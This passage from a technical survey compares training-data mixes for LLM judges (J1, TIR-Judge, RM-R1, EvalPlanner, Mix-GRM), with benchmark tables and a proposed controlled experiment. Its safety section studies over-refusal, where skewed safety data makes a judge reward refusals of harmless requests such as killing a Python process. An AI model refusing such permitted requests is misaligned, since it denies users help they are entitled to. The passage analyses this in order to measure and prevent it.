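TIR-Judge's reward also depends on each prompt's domain label. On a safety or general helpfulness prompt, a correct verdict earns 1 only if the judge didn't call Python, and 0.1 if it did. This teaches the judge when to use code as well as how. Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data with code execution turned off. It did slightly better on RM-Bench's chat and safety pairs, where code wasn't needed, but worse on reasoning and instruction following.

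J1, by Whitehouse and colleagues, uses GRPO and compares rewards, formats and instructions to the judge, but it always trains on the same 22,000 pairs, so it does not test the effect of the data mix. No published experiment appears to vary the share of math in a judge's training data in steps, say from 10% to 30% to 50%, so there is no good basis for recommending a ratio.

### Does chat data harm math?

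In the EvalPlanner experiment, training on WildChat alone raised the reasoning score by 3.3 points. But a 2026 experiment with the judge Mix-GRM shows that habits that suit chat can hurt a judge's performance when it applies them to math.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, divide judging into preference tasks, where people's tastes decide, and correctness tasks, where an answer is right or wrong. They started from ordinary written judgments and broke each one into units, each with a criterion, a comparison of the answers on that criterion, and a small verdict. They then built two kinds of training text from these units:

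- For "breadth", they sampled several judgments of the same pair, merged their units, and dropped the criteria that came up least often. The result covers many qualities, such as tone, clarity and accuracy.
- For "depth", they had a model solve the task first, kept about three criteria at most, and rewrote each comparison in light of the solution.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model imitated 9,000 such judgments and then trained with GRPO on 21,000 pairs, with only the verdict reward. The data came from HelpSteer3, WildGuardMix, OffsetBias and the same math and code sources as RM-R1. The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

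| Style of the imitated judgments | Preference, before GRPO | Preference, after | Correctness, before GRPO | Correctness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Breadth for everything | 69.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Depth for everything | 65.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Breadth for preference, depth for correctness | 70.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

The breadth judge, which learned to list many criteria for everything, scored 4.9 points lower on correctness than the ordinary judge. A plausible reason is that a wrong answer can score better on tone, clarity and detail while losing only on accuracy. The opposite mistake, training a depth judge to solve the task first for everything, did less harm. It lowered preference scores at the imitation stage, but after GRPO the depth judge matched the breadth judge on preference and beat it by 6.2 points on correctness.

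Zhang and colleagues think GRPO teaches a judge that can reason in both styles to choose better between them, using breadth for preference and depth for correctness. RM-R1 makes a similar choice explicit by having the judge classify each prompt first. The comparison varies the reasoning style but keeps the data sources the same, so it can't show the effect of using more or fewer math pairs.

One mix can improve a judge much more on correctness than on preference. GRPO raised the ordinary judge by 4.2 points on correctness and by 0.7 on preference. J1's 70-billion-parameter judge showed the same pattern on the two halves of PPE, even though most of its training prompts came from WildChat. Some of this difference is surely due to the preference labels, which no judge can predict very well.

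The labels can also conflict. HelpSteer3 labels its code pairs based on readability as well as correctness. If a mix combines those pairs with pairs labelled by running tests, the judge may get opposite rewards for the same preference. It can avoid this only if the prompt specifies which standard applies. An easy way to do that would be to add a line to the judge's instructions, such as "judge only whether the code works".

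RM-R1 reports one sign of harm in the other direction. Plain GRPO lowered its score on RewardBench's easy chat category by 3.3 points, or about 12 of 358 pairs, though imitating a teacher first avoided most of the drop. A mix that leans towards reasoning might cause such a drop, but math data doesn't always do so, since EvalPlanner's math-only version scored higher on easy chat than its starting model.

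### Safety pulls in two directions

Safety data should teach a judge to prefer refusals when a request is harmful, such as one for help with poisoning a neighbor, and helpful answers when a request only sounds harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. A judge that prefers refusals in the second case will teach a policy to refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

The balance of harmful and harmless prompts within the safety data matters at least as much as the safety data's share of the whole mix. If 80% of the safety pairs have harmful prompts, a judge that always prefers the refusal will match 80% of the labels without reading the request. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it would match only 50%.

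Once the judge consistently favors refusals, GRPO is slow to correct it. If the judge picks the refusal in 97% of its rollouts on a harmless prompt, only 22% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one correct verdict. A designer could add harmless prompts on which the judge's verdicts still vary between rollouts, or train it to imitate good judgments of such prompts before GRPO.

The published sources handle this conflict in different ways. RM-R1 and Mix-GRM use WildGuardMix. RM-R1 uses the Skywork-80K version, which has both harmful and benign prompts and so covers both directions of the conflict. TIR-Judge takes its safety pairs from Safe-RLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differ on which response is better.

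In the Skywork group's work on scalar models, too many adversarial safety pairs hurt general accuracy, and harmlessness labels alone were a poor guide to what most users prefer. Rewarding a judge for its verdicts would push it towards the same labels.

Judges can also improve on safety without any dedicated safety data. EvalPlanner's score in RewardBench's safety category rose from 82.8% to 90.1% after training on math pairs alone. J1's training mix has no safety set either, though some WildChat users may have asked for harmful things. Its 8-billion-parameter judge improved from 64.4% to 85.6% in the same category. Earlier training had presumably already taught these judges which requests call for a refusal. In one example from Saha and colleagues, a user asks for a discriminatory joke about disabled people. Before it is given either answer, EvalPlanner writes a plan that lists respect as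 the first criterion and includes a polite refusal as an example of a good answer.

Relying on the starting model in this way is risky with small models. Two versions of TIR-Judge were trained on the same 26,000 pairs without a teacher. On RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 82.7% on safety and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 62.9%, although the smaller one was slightly better at math. When the smaller model first imitated judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored higher on safety (73.1%) but lower on math (78.1% instead of 86.4%).

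Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench's safety category, while a model trained on the same data to answer without reasoning scored 85.5%. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored higher, 90.7% to 89.5%. A long chain of reasoning may give a small model more chances to abandon a correct initial judgment, but nobody has tested this explanation.

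These are all single scores, which can hide the conflict. If a test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a judge that is right on 90% of the harmful ones and 70% of the harmless ones gets the same average as a judge with the figures reversed. The first would train a policy that refuses too much, and the second would train one that complies too readily. Reporting the two figures separately would take no extra work, because the benchmarks already record which prompts should get a refusal.

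### Can 22,000 pairs beat 420,000?

Whitehouse and colleagues say that J1 does better than other reasoning judges despite being trained on a tenth of the data or less. They credit both the quality of their synthetic pairs and their training method. Their best judge scored 76.8% on PPE Correctness, compared with 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM, which was trained on more than ten times as many pairs.

The scores below include other judges and, where available, the starting model's own score:

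| Judge | Training pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, Llama 8B | 22,000 | 54.7 | 59.2 |
| J1, Llama 70B | 22,000 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| J1, Qwen3 32B | 22,000 | 66.5 | 76.8 |
| TIR-Judge, Qwen3 4B | 26,000 | 60.4 | 76.3 |
| TIR-Judge, Qwen3 8B | 26,000 | 65.5 | 75.7 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 73,000 | – | 75.6 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 420,000 | – | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 237,000 | – | 59.8 |

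The choice of starting model could explain much of J1's 17.0-point lead over DeepSeek-GRM. The best and worst J1 judges were trained on the same pairs, yet their scores differ by 17.6 points. Qwen3 32B was already 6.7 points ahead of the finished DeepSeek-GRM before it was trained on any of J1's data.

Gains over the starting model are a fairer measure of the data than final scores, and J1 still looks good on them. *Reward Reasoning Model* lists Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek-GRM's starting model, at 61.5% on the general-knowledge, math and science parts of PPE Correctness. DeepSeek-GRM averages 63.1% on those parts, a gain of 1.6 points. J1's Llama 8B judge gained 6.1 points on them, from 56.9% to 62.9%. But a weaker model has more room to improve, and J1's math pairs come from the same dataset as PPE's.

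The number of pairs also leaves out what the starting model had already learned. RM-R1's best version and both Reward Reasoning Model judges started from models that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 on about 800,000 examples. Chen and colleagues point out that their other version of RM-R1 needed only 8,700 examples of written reasoning and scored nearly as well, at 81.2% versus 81.5% over three benchmarks. A full count for J1 would also include whatever Qwen3 had learned about reasoning before it was trained on J1's 22,000 pairs.

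Several earlier judges share a starting model, Llama 3.1 70B, which removes one of these differences. Saha and colleagues list their scores:

| Judge | Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator | 20,000 | 90.0 | 73.6 | 48.3 |
| EvalPlanner | 22,000 | 93.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 |
| Skywork-Critic | 80,000 | 93.3 | 74.1 | 57.1 |
| SFR-Judge, from Salesforce | 680,000 | 92.7 | – | – |

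On RewardBench, EvalPlanner, trained on 22,000 pairs, beat a judge trained on 680,000. On JudgeBench, Skywork-Critic beat EvalPlanner by 6.2 points, or about 22 of the benchmark's 350 pairs, mostly because it did better on knowledge and math. So a small training set can be enough for one benchmark but not another, even with the same starting model.

Salesforce later trained FARE, a family of judges, by imitation. Zhang and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version was trained on 2.5 million examples and averaged 75.9% over five benchmarks. Mix-GRM averaged 75.1% after imitating 9,000 judgments and 79.4% after GRPO. FARE did better on one of the five benchmarks, RMB, scoring 83.2% to Mix-GRM's 80.1%. The comparison includes no version of FARE trained on fewer examples, so the extra examples may still have helped. But it suggests that imitating millions of judgments is an inefficient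 way to get what a few thousand well-structured ones and some reinforcement learning can provide.

To separate the method from the data, EvalPlanner is the best comparison for J1, since both used the same collection of pairs. With Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model, the RewardBench scores were:

- 69.5% before training
- 82.6% for a scalar model trained on the pairs
- 83.0% for EvalPlanner
- 85.7% for J1

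Any of the three methods was enough to get most of the improvement on this benchmark, which suggests the pairs are good. The method mattered more on PPE, which includes human votes. There, the untrained model scored 55.6%, EvalPlanner 54.3%, the scalar model 57.5% and J1 59.8%.

J1's advantage over EvalPlanner was smaller at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Across five benchmarks, J1 averaged 75.0% and EvalPlanner 73.2% at 70 billion, compared with 61.9% and 56.2% at 8 billion. On RewardBench, the 70-billion-parameter EvalPlanner scored slightly higher than J1, 93.8% to 93.3%.

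EvalPlanner's results also suggest that new judgments help more than extra pairs. The judge scored 92.5% when it trained on all 22,000 pairs in one round. It scored 93.9% when it trained on 5,000 pairs first, then wrote new judgments for the other 17,000 and trained on those. GRPO has the judge write new judgments throughout training, which may be one reason J1 got more from the same pairs.

J1 supports a modest version of its claim, that about 20,000 pairs can produce a judge that competes with judges trained on far more, given a capable starting model and online reinforcement learning. J1 doesn't show that its pairs are better than anyone else's, because nobody has trained the same model in the same way on 22,000 pairs drawn from the larger sets.

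### What a fair test of a mix would hold fixed

Suppose a team wants to know whether math pairs help a judge with chat. It could train the same model four times:

1. on 10,000 chat pairs
2. on 10,000 chat pairs and 10,000 math pairs
3. on 20,000 chat pairs
4. on 20,000 math pairs

Comparing the first two runs would show whether adding math helps or harms the judge's performance on chat. Comparing the second and third would show whether the money for another 10,000 pairs is better spent on math or on chat. Studies that keep the total number of pairs fixed can make these two questions hard to separate. If performance on chat drops when math replaces half of the chat pairs, the judge may simply have had less chat to learn from.

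If each run makes one pass over its data, the first run gets half as many updates as the others. A second pass would equalize the number of updates but train on each pair twice. Trying the first run with one pass and with two would show whether the difference matters.

Math and chat pairs also differ in ways mostly unrelated to subject. Math labels tend to be more accurate, and the judge's pass rates usually differ between the two sets. If training on math seems to work better, the reason might therefore only be clean labels or middling difficulty. The team could choose chat pairs on which several annotators agreed, and match the two sets by pass rate before training. For a tougher check, it could flip math labels at random until they are about as noisy as the chat labels.

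Each run needs repeating with different random seeds, since the gaps between mixes are often only two or three points. The team should also use the same held-out pairs for every run when choosing which version of each judge to report. Choosing by a math-heavy benchmark would favor the math-heavy mix.

Scores from other papers can't replace the missing runs, even for the same model on the same benchmark. *Reward Reasoning Model* lists DeepSeek-R1 at 84.9% on RewardBench, while Whitehouse and colleagues list it at 90.6%. In the safety category, the scores are 73.3% and 86.4%. Different judge instructions or model versions could explain the gap, which is larger than the effect of any mix measured so far.
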